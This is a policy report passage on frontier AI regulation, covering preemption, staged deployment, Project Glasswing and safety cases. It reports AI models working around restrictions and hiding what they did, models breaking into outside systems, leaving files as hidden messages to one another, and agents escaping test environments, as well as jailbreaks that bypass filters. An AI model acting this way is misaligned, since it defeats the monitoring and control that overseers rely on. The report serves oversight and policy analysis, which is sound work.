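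The FRONTIER Act is more limited and would bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $30 million, compared with California's current maximum of $1 million per violation.

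The sponsors still intend the act to preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, doubts that the federal version would survive a court challenge. It also objects that FRONTIER dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so employees could lose their jobs for reporting a danger to the government. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption in place, neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules.

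Timing could create a similar gap. The FRONTIER Act gives developers at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. If preemption began immediately, large developers could spend that year with neither a state nor a federal duty to follow a published framework. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the same concern about OpenAI's blueprint, under which Congress could displace state laws long before CAISI had working tests. It cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents as a comparison. Four years later, the government had still not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

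The developers disagree about how much the federal government should take over. OpenAI wants a single national framework for frontier safety. In its June framework, Anthropic would accept federal rules overriding state laws only if they matched or exceeded the strongest measures it proposed, though its October draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Stan reported that the Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would also override state AI laws. In contrast, Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

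The case for a single federal rule is strongest for paperwork and for the decision to release a model, since letting each of the 50 states veto a release would be unworkable. It is much weaker for audits and whistleblower protection, because a company can follow the strictest state's rule everywhere without changing its product. Congress could also delay preempting state laws until the federal duties took effect and courts had ruled on any early challenge.

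### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

A law can set a broad duty, such as "keep test environments isolated," or a detailed one, such as "before every hacking test, try to reach the internet from inside the environment and record the result." Detailed rules are easier to check, but officials have to know what to write. A broad duty would have covered the open connection that let Claude models reach real companies in the summer of 2026, but a detailed rule drafted before then might have specified only encryption and passwords.

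Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles while regulators supervise developers closely and quickly build expertise, then turning more of the principles into specific rules as regulators learn which practices work. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. Broad principles give a developer that doesn't want to improve them plenty of room to do the minimum.

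The Senate draft's main requirement is a principle that developers have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would require detailed rules sooner, giving officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing auditors. Given how long White House reviews and public comment can take, officials would struggle to meet that deadline and might copy current industry practice to save time.

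Principles also leave more to officials' judgment, so they are a poor basis for a veto. An administration could claim that almost any model breached a duty to be "safe." A regulator could enforce a broad duty at first through questions, warnings and orders to fix a problem, and reserve fines for developers that ignored them. Blocking a release should require something more specific, such as the model failing a test that the developer knew about in advance, or evidence of an imminent attack.

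## What does staged deployment reveal, and what does it miss?

Tests before release cover only the uses that testers think of. Staged deployment adds evidence from real use, starting with groups small enough or chosen carefully enough that a fault should do little damage. Economists have modeled such trials as a way to learn about harm before it spreads. In practice, someone also has to decide beforehand what would count as a bad result.

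### Four stages and the decisions between them

A developer can release a model first to its own staff, then to vetted partners, then to a capped number of ordinary users, and finally to everyone. The table gives one possible set of rules for a model that is unusually good at hacking.

| Stage | Who gets in | What to measure | What permits the next step | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
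| Internal deployment | A small test group, then all staff | Attempts to get around restrictions during long, realistic tasks | No severe attempt in an agreed number of monitored tasks | A severe attempt, especially one the monitors missed |
| Vetted partners | Organizations that maintain widely used software | Flaws found, flaws fixed, and misuse of access | Partners have fixed an agreed share of the worst flaws, and the public version's safeguards have passed their tests | A partner loses control of its access |
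| Capped access | A few thousand users who have proved their identity | Jailbreaks, harmless requests blocked, and time taken to detect misuse | The developer quickly catches most of the fake attacks that testers plant | A jailbreak that gives attackers help they could not get elsewhere |
| General release | Everyone | The same things at full scale | No further stage | A serious problem that a narrower fix cannot stop |

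Writing down the last two columns in advance makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. Companies have been much clearer about who gets access than about what would make them stop a deployment.

### The first day inside the company

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026, before letting most of its staff use it. Because early signs during training suggested a large jump in ability, the company spent 24 hours keeping the model away from tools for acting on company systems and let only a small group work with it. Several teams ran about a dozen assessments at once, including replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to talk the model into stealing its own weights. They found no sign of a consistent harmful goal, and staff began using the model on February 24.

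The most worrying behavior appeared only after that. Early versions sometimes worked around restrictions and, in a few cases, tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed its training in response.

Anthropic says the review missed this because long tasks are hard to simulate, the worst behavior was rare, and a one-day deadline led the teams to concentrate on blatant failures. The small test group also gave the model less varied work than a whole company would. Any early stage has this problem, because restricting access to limit the damage also reduces what people can learn.

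OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. It then used those failures to write new tests and build a monitor that can interrupt a session. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored access with better tests in place, which is how staged deployment should work. However, replaying old failures provides little evidence of whether the safeguards would catch new kinds.

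### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. It instead gave access to organizations that could use the model for defense, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction.

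According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

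It is less clear how much of this the new model made possible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found from public evidence that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore made sense mainly because of what it could do for attackers, since the credits may explain as much of the defenders' gains as the model does.

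### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Its dashboard tracking this work (Anthropic, 2026) shows how the numbers had shrunk by November 2.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
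| Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers, including 3,225 it sent without outside review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. One critic, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower number of fixes. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic does not name a flaw in the ledger until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference.

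VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the program look worse than it is. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of those findings, and maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*), and nobody outside the program can count those. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The company replies that publishing details before a fix would help attackers. It posts a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each open-source finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the details.

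Fixing software flaws takes people, and some projects have very few. More than 100 developers worked on Firefox's fixes over about two months. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing programs, runs it alone as a hobby and received 372 reports in one email. He saw no false alarms in a first batch (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). The project's policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours.

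Other maintainers have had to sort through weaker reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analyzed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not security flaws and 6 were low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Severity ratings were also too high. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

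AI can write fixes too, but somebody has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complex flaws under varying conditions. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better. Companies repairing their own code already move faster than volunteers. Anthropic's customers used an older model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though the company did not report how many of those fixes were complete.

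This stage has uncovered many flaws, but the number of fixes that users have installed would be a better measure of its success. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until it is fixed, and a list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers who stole it. The number of attacks is harder to interpret. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because defenders had a successful head start.

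### From 200 organizations to everyone

On June 2, Anthropic opened the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Defenders had not finished patching by then. As of May 22, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic had made general release depend on safeguards instead. In May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still described them as "yet to develop." By June 9 they were "robust enough for a general release," according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety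 guardrails" (Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026)).

Anthropic may well have finished the safeguards that week, after months of work. It had evidence for its confidence, including a public bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But AISI had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic had not published a pass mark, so outsiders could not tell whether AISI's result counted as a pass.

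Waiting longer had another drawback besides the lost benefits. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Defenders' head start would shrink as those companies caught up, so the restricted stage could not last until volunteers had fixed everything.

Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block more than necessary so that it could release the model quickly. The filters sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, but they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. This tradeoff was reasonable for most customers but poor for biologists.

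Anthropic skipped the capped stage for Fable 5, and the government took the model offline three days after launch because of a bypass. A few weeks with several thousand ordinary users might have exposed the bypass while far fewer customers depended on the model. The vetted stage became permanent for Mythos. When Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). This arrangement lets those partners keep using abilities that may never be safe to offer to everyone.

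### How much a clean trial proves

The 3/n rule for tests without a failure also applies to a staged trial, and it takes one line to derive. Suppose each use of a model has the same small chance p of causing a serious incident, and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no incident in n uses is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean trial leaves plausible, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

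(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Even if a trial of 100,000 sessions produces no serious incidents, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a popular service that handled 100 million sessions would have about 3,000 incidents. For a trial of n sessions, a single incident would raise the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

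The formula also suggests how fast access should grow. If one stage produces no incidents and the next is ten times as large, the expected number of incidents in the next stage is at most about 30, because 3/n × 10n = 30. If the next stage is a thousand times as large, the expected number is up to 3,000. The size of the trial cancels out, so the limit depends only on how many times larger the next stage is. A regulator could ask how many incidents of a given kind society would accept and limit the increase accordingly. For an incident that could kill thousands of people, no increase would be small enough, and evidence of safety would have to come from something other than staged deployment.

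Anthropic's one-day review illustrates the same problem. The company found that early versions of Mythos Preview tried to conceal forbidden actions in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Real trials provide weaker evidence than the formula implies. If one company runs 2,000 similar sessions, they don't count as 2,000 independent trials. Monitors may also miss incidents, and if they catch only half, the upper limit on the incident rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

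The most serious problem is that attackers adapt. A trial limited to trusted companies may include no attackers, and then even a million clean sessions provide almost no evidence about attacks. A bounty is a better test because participants are trying to break the safeguards. But if each hour of effort had the same chance of success, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would still be consistent with a rate as high as one every 333 hours. After release, 10,000 curious people spending three hours each would put in 30,000 hours, enough at that rate to find as many as 90 jailbreaks.

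Even that calculation is too optimistic. Attackers read one another's results, so later hours of searching are more productive than earlier ones, and a single published method lets thousands of people succeed without searching. A criminal who finds a jailbreak while access is capped is also better off keeping it secret until general release, when heavier traffic makes its use harder to detect.

Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale, and it keeps records of all traffic on these models for 30 days partly for this reason. A trial should therefore measure how long the developer takes to detect and stop an attack. Testers can plant attacks and time the response without waiting for a rare event.

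### Driverless cars in California

California regulates driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a trained driver in the car, another for testing without one, and a third for use by the public. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Each permit can limit where, when and how fast the cars drive. In June 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got permission to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco. It could use up to 30 cars, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour.

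In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

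The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 after finding the cars unsafe, and it accused the company of misrepresenting what the cars could do. They disagreed partly over whether Cruise had told officials about the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown them the video. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report about the crash with federal safety regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

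Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver before the crash, but crashes in which another vehicle throws a pedestrian in front of the car are too rare for a trial to reveal reliably. The stages helped more with the response, because the DMV could return Cruise to testing with safety drivers instead of banning its cars entirely. Waymo, which had done nothing wrong, kept its permits.

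Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, reported by Fortune, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are common enough to compare over that distance, but deaths are too rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. That figure comes from applying the 3/n rule to the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

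In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its city service, which provides more than half a million rides a week, kept running. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Despite its good average record, Waymo lost permission for driverless rides in the one setting where its cars had failed, but it could keep operating elsewhere.

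An AI regulator could try to separate uses the same way, restricting a model's hacking abilities while still allowing it to translate documents. But a car's location is easy to check, and passengers can't persuade the car to enter a closed freeway, whereas users can try to fool the filters that limit an AI model. Witnesses and victims also report car crashes to the police, but the companies that Claude models broke into didn't notice the intrusions.

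### Models that nobody can call back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot return to an earlier stage of release. Supporters of open models can reply that the developer could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights only if that trial went well. This would reveal some faults, but the trial would have to include a version without safeguards, because people who download the weights can remove them. The model's good behavior on the developer's servers is weak evidence of how it would behave without those safeguards.

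Open release also helps defenders, since a volunteer or a small hospital could use the model without anyone's permission. This argument is strongest for models that add little to what attackers can already get, and much weaker for a model like Mythos Preview.

### Risk before the first stage

A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Under its new procedures, monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can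 show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

About a month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet anyway. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Each model also needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

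These pauses weaken the case for any scheme whose first decision comes at release. The alternative is to treat training and internal deployment as stages with their own entry conditions, as OpenAI now does. The delays seem manageable, since the September pause lasted 11 days and the company released a new flagship model in mid-November. However, both pauses were voluntary, and a company in a closer race might not have stopped. A law could go further than California's summaries of internal risk by requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment and get an outside check before restarting. It should exempt small experiments, because holding up every training run would also delay safety research.

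### The firms that get in first

Early access is valuable, and someone has to choose who gets it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing at its launch as limited to "a few major technology companies." The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got access from the first day, and JPMorganChase could use its access to look for flaws. Smaller security firms and community banks did not have these advantages.

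Anthropic says it chose organizations whose security protects others. It estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a community bank that uses Windows benefits too, even without access to the model. This is a good argument where software is widely shared, but those fixes don't protect a program that a regional hospital wrote for itself. The hospital also could not qualify for access under a test based on 100 million people.

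A fairer scheme would publish its selection criteria, let anyone apply and set aside places for small organizations. It would also limit partners to defensive work, as Glasswing's terms did, so they could not use the model to gain an advantage in their ordinary business. A fixed end date would help too, but only if the developer had the safeguards for wider access ready by then.

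## What is a safety case, and can a legal decision rest on one?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite its "Critical" rating for hacking, it relied on a judgment that the model's safeguards would hold. A safety case puts such a judgment in writing, as a structured argument with enough evidence for other people to check it. In some industries, regulators license a plant or a railway only after accepting its safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using safety cases for the most capable AI models.

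### The parts of the argument

A safety case begins with a main claim, for example that a model is safe enough to offer to the public. The developer describes the setting in which the claim holds, including who can use the model, which safeguards are running and when the case expires. The developer then divides the main claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and supplies evidence for each. A careful developer also lists the objections that would defeat each claim, which safety engineers call defeaters, and explains why they don't apply.

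An independent reviewer examines the safety case, and a company's board or a regulator then decides whether to act on it. Everyone starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

Unlike a safety case, a checklist of required tests does not make the developer explain why the results are acceptable. If a law required every developer to run a hacking test, hire outside testers and encrypt the model's weights, a developer could comply even if its model broke into every network in the test. Officials could add a pass mark, but then they would have to work out which score was safe enough.

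Checklists are cheaper to follow than safety cases, officials can enforce them consistently, and outsiders can see what the rules are. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a reviewer who has to use judgment may favor the company. Buhl and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. They think safety cases probably suit frontier AI because it has few developers, those developers can afford the work and know more than regulators do, and nobody yet knows which fixed rules would keep the risk low enough.

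### An example

A hypothetical model, Model M, hacks about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Its developer wants to release it and claims that doing so will not materially raise the success of serious cyberattacks.

The claim is useful only once the developer defines its terms. A serious attack could be one that does at least $100 million in damage or shuts down an essential service, such as a hospital. A material rise could mean more than five additional successful attacks a year. The setting also needs limits. The case applies only while the public can reach Model M solely through the developer's servers and a particular version of the filters is running. It expires after six months, or sooner if the developer gives the model new tools.

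Model M could contribute to an attack if a customer got help from it, if a thief ran a stolen copy, or if the model attacked something on its own. The developer needs to address each possibility and show that it has not overlooked any others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters block nearly all requests for serious help with an attack | Outside experts try to get past the filters | A jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack |
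| Staff stop the attackers who get past the filters before they do damage | Testers plant fake attacks and time the response | Attackers who divide the work among many accounts |
| Nobody can steal the model | An outside team tries to steal it | A forgotten copy on a poorly protected server |
| The model does not attack systems on its own | Staff monitor it during long, realistic tasks | A break-in like those of summer 2026 |
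| There is no other important way for the model to contribute | Independent reviewers look for one and study other developers' incidents | An incident that fits none of the other claims |

A test like AISI's Zero Energy would not support any of these claims, because the institute had switched off the safeguards. But it can rule out an easier argument, that the model is too weak to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues used this "inability argument" in their 2024 sketch of a safety case. Their hypothetical developer listed dangerous abilities and showed that its model lacked them. It also left a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and had to write a new case once the model had used up that margin.

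Developers of the most capable models can no longer use the inability argument for hacking. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI gave Astra a "Critical" rating, the first for any of its models. A safety case for such a model has to rely on safeguards, which is harder because the evidence has to cover what attackers will try as well as what the model can do.

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer would have to show that the model could not cause serious harm even without them, with enough margin to cover every later improvement to the model.

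### How doubt about one claim spreads

Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get Model M's help. If the filters miss 2% of them, 20 get through. If staff stop 90% of those in time, 2 attacks succeed. That is below the limit of five, so the main claim holds as long as the model causes no attacks in other ways.

Then somebody publishes a jailbreak, and the filters start to miss 20% of attempts. Now 200 get through and 20 attacks succeed. The claim about staff still holds, but the main claim is now false. The result could be worse, because a jailbreak that gets past the filters may also make an attack look innocent to staff. If staff stopped only half of the 200, 100 attacks would succeed.

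The developer could repair the case in either of two ways:

- It could improve the filters and show that they miss no more than 5% of attempts, including attempts by people who know the jailbreak.
- It could leave the filters alone and show that staff now stop at least 97.5% of the attacks that get through.

Rerunning the original tests would not help, because the filters passed them before anyone knew about the jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, about 60 independent attempts without a success would support the 5% limit on misses, and about 30 planted attacks without a miss would support the claim that staff stop 90%. A developer could run both tests in a week or two, but it would be hard to find testers who are as skilled as the real attackers and whose attempts differ enough to count as independent.

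Some claims have no failure rate, so reviewers can only say how confident they are in each one, and their doubts can add up. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five claims about Model M, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. If their confidence in one claim falls to 60%, they can be at most 60% confident that the whole argument works, and perhaps only 40%.

Claims can also fail together if they depend on the same thing. OpenAI's models, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. Both barriers depended on one internal service that supplied software packages. The models left files there as messages to one another and also used it to reach the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures.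 A reviewer should therefore ask which claims depend on the same equipment, test or team.

### From oil platforms to the Nimrod

Safety cases developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had shown that a design was safe by following fixed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that the rules did not make companies think through the dangers of their own systems. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for every offshore installation, and British law soon required operators to get the regulator's acceptance of each one. Nuclear plants and railways have similar requirements, and safety cases are now also used for military aircraft and driverless cars.

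Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Major accidents are rare, which makes it hard to compare companies that use safety cases with those that don't. Most practitioners think the method works, while its critics think it can create false confidence.

The critics' best example is the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written it, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

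Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him as saying that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. The fleet's history should have worried them, because it included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had not caused alarm, as Haddon-Cave mentioned in a later speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *PIPER 25 OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*.

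The review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Lord Cullen had described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves," and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* applies his description to the Nimrod.

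A frontier developer could easily make the same mistake. If its last four models caused no disaster, its staff may assume that the fifth is safe, especially with a launch date approaching. They could copy most of the previous safety case and change the model's name. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases," so that writers would start by looking for danger. He also advised against heavy use of PowerPoint because it leads people to watch instead of think, and he later reminded the nuclear industry of this advice (Haddon-Cave, 2017). A regulator could go further and pay someone outside the company to write the best possible case against release, then require the developer to answer it.

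### What developers do now

Companies have adopted parts of the method voluntarily. Many of their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including Google DeepMind's. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. The company has extended this approach to some large internal deployments. It judges its own safety cases, without an outside decision.

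OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is looser. It lets the company release a model with dangerous abilities once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

After the break-ins, OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It says safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected behavior as they become more capable.

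OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews in which the company assesses both the model and its safeguards before each wider use. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release. The safety argument changes at each stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm by itself. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so isolation offers much less protection and OpenAI depends more on alignment, filters and monitoring.

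An incident in September, when an OpenAI agent accidentally gained internet access, shows how events can test a safety case. While working on a training task, the agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the work did not stop for 2.5 hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. The incident disproved the claim that the model could not reach the internet, but supported the claim that monitors would notice an escape. It also contradicted the claim that staff would stop an escape quickly, since the procedures OpenAI had announced in August would have allowed about an hour. OpenAI then added two independent barriers. Its new stop order takes effect in 35 seconds, but people still have to decide to give it.

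These documents describe how OpenAI makes decisions. An outsider could check the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra only if the company also showed the claims it made about that model, the limit it applied and the evidence it accepted.

### How safe is safe enough?

The limit of five additional attacks in the Model M example was arbitrary, and a real developer would have no agreed figure to use instead. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" could mean almost anything. In the discussion of *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post from August 2026, one participant described a literature search of company frameworks and the EU Code, done with Claude's help. The search found numbers for the capability that should force a developer to act, but none for how well the developer's safeguards must then work. The search was informal and could have missed something, but its result is consistent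 with the policies' vague wording.

Buhl and colleagues suggested, only as an illustration, that the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people should be less than one in ten million per year. Testing alone could never show that a model met this limit, because by the 3/n rule that would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. A developer would have to combine many weaker pieces of evidence, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about how strong the combined evidence was.

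Supporters of safety cases can reply that every release already involves a decision about acceptable risk, and a safety case makes that decision visible. That is a good reason to write one, but not to let the developer choose the limit, because most of the people at risk are outside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale is modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. It would not supply a probability, but reviewers would judge all developers against the same requirements.

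### Who writes the case, and who checks it?

Developers know their models best, so it makes sense for them to write the case. But they also want it to conclude that the model is safe, and they choose which tests to run and how to describe the results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported having the final say over which outside findings appeared in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The assessors OpenAI embedded in November 2026 have more freedom to publish, and the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and cooling-off periods.

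These rules should make the assessors more independent, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. Independent assessors also need a duty to examine the evidence. A law could require them to list the evidence they read, the claims they tried to disprove and the questions the developer did not answer.

Few people are qualified to review safety cases, as the shortage of government testers already shows, and a safety case takes more judgment to review than a checklist. Templates would help. Reviewers could also concentrate on what had changed since the last model, but only if someone regularly re-examined the unchanged parts. Otherwise an old mistake would pass from one case to the next.

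The methods are also immature. The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI's capabilities have outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear during development. AISI wants to help the industry develop best practices that could later become formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

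Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This is a serious problem for the last claim about Model M, that it could not contribute to an attack in any other important way.

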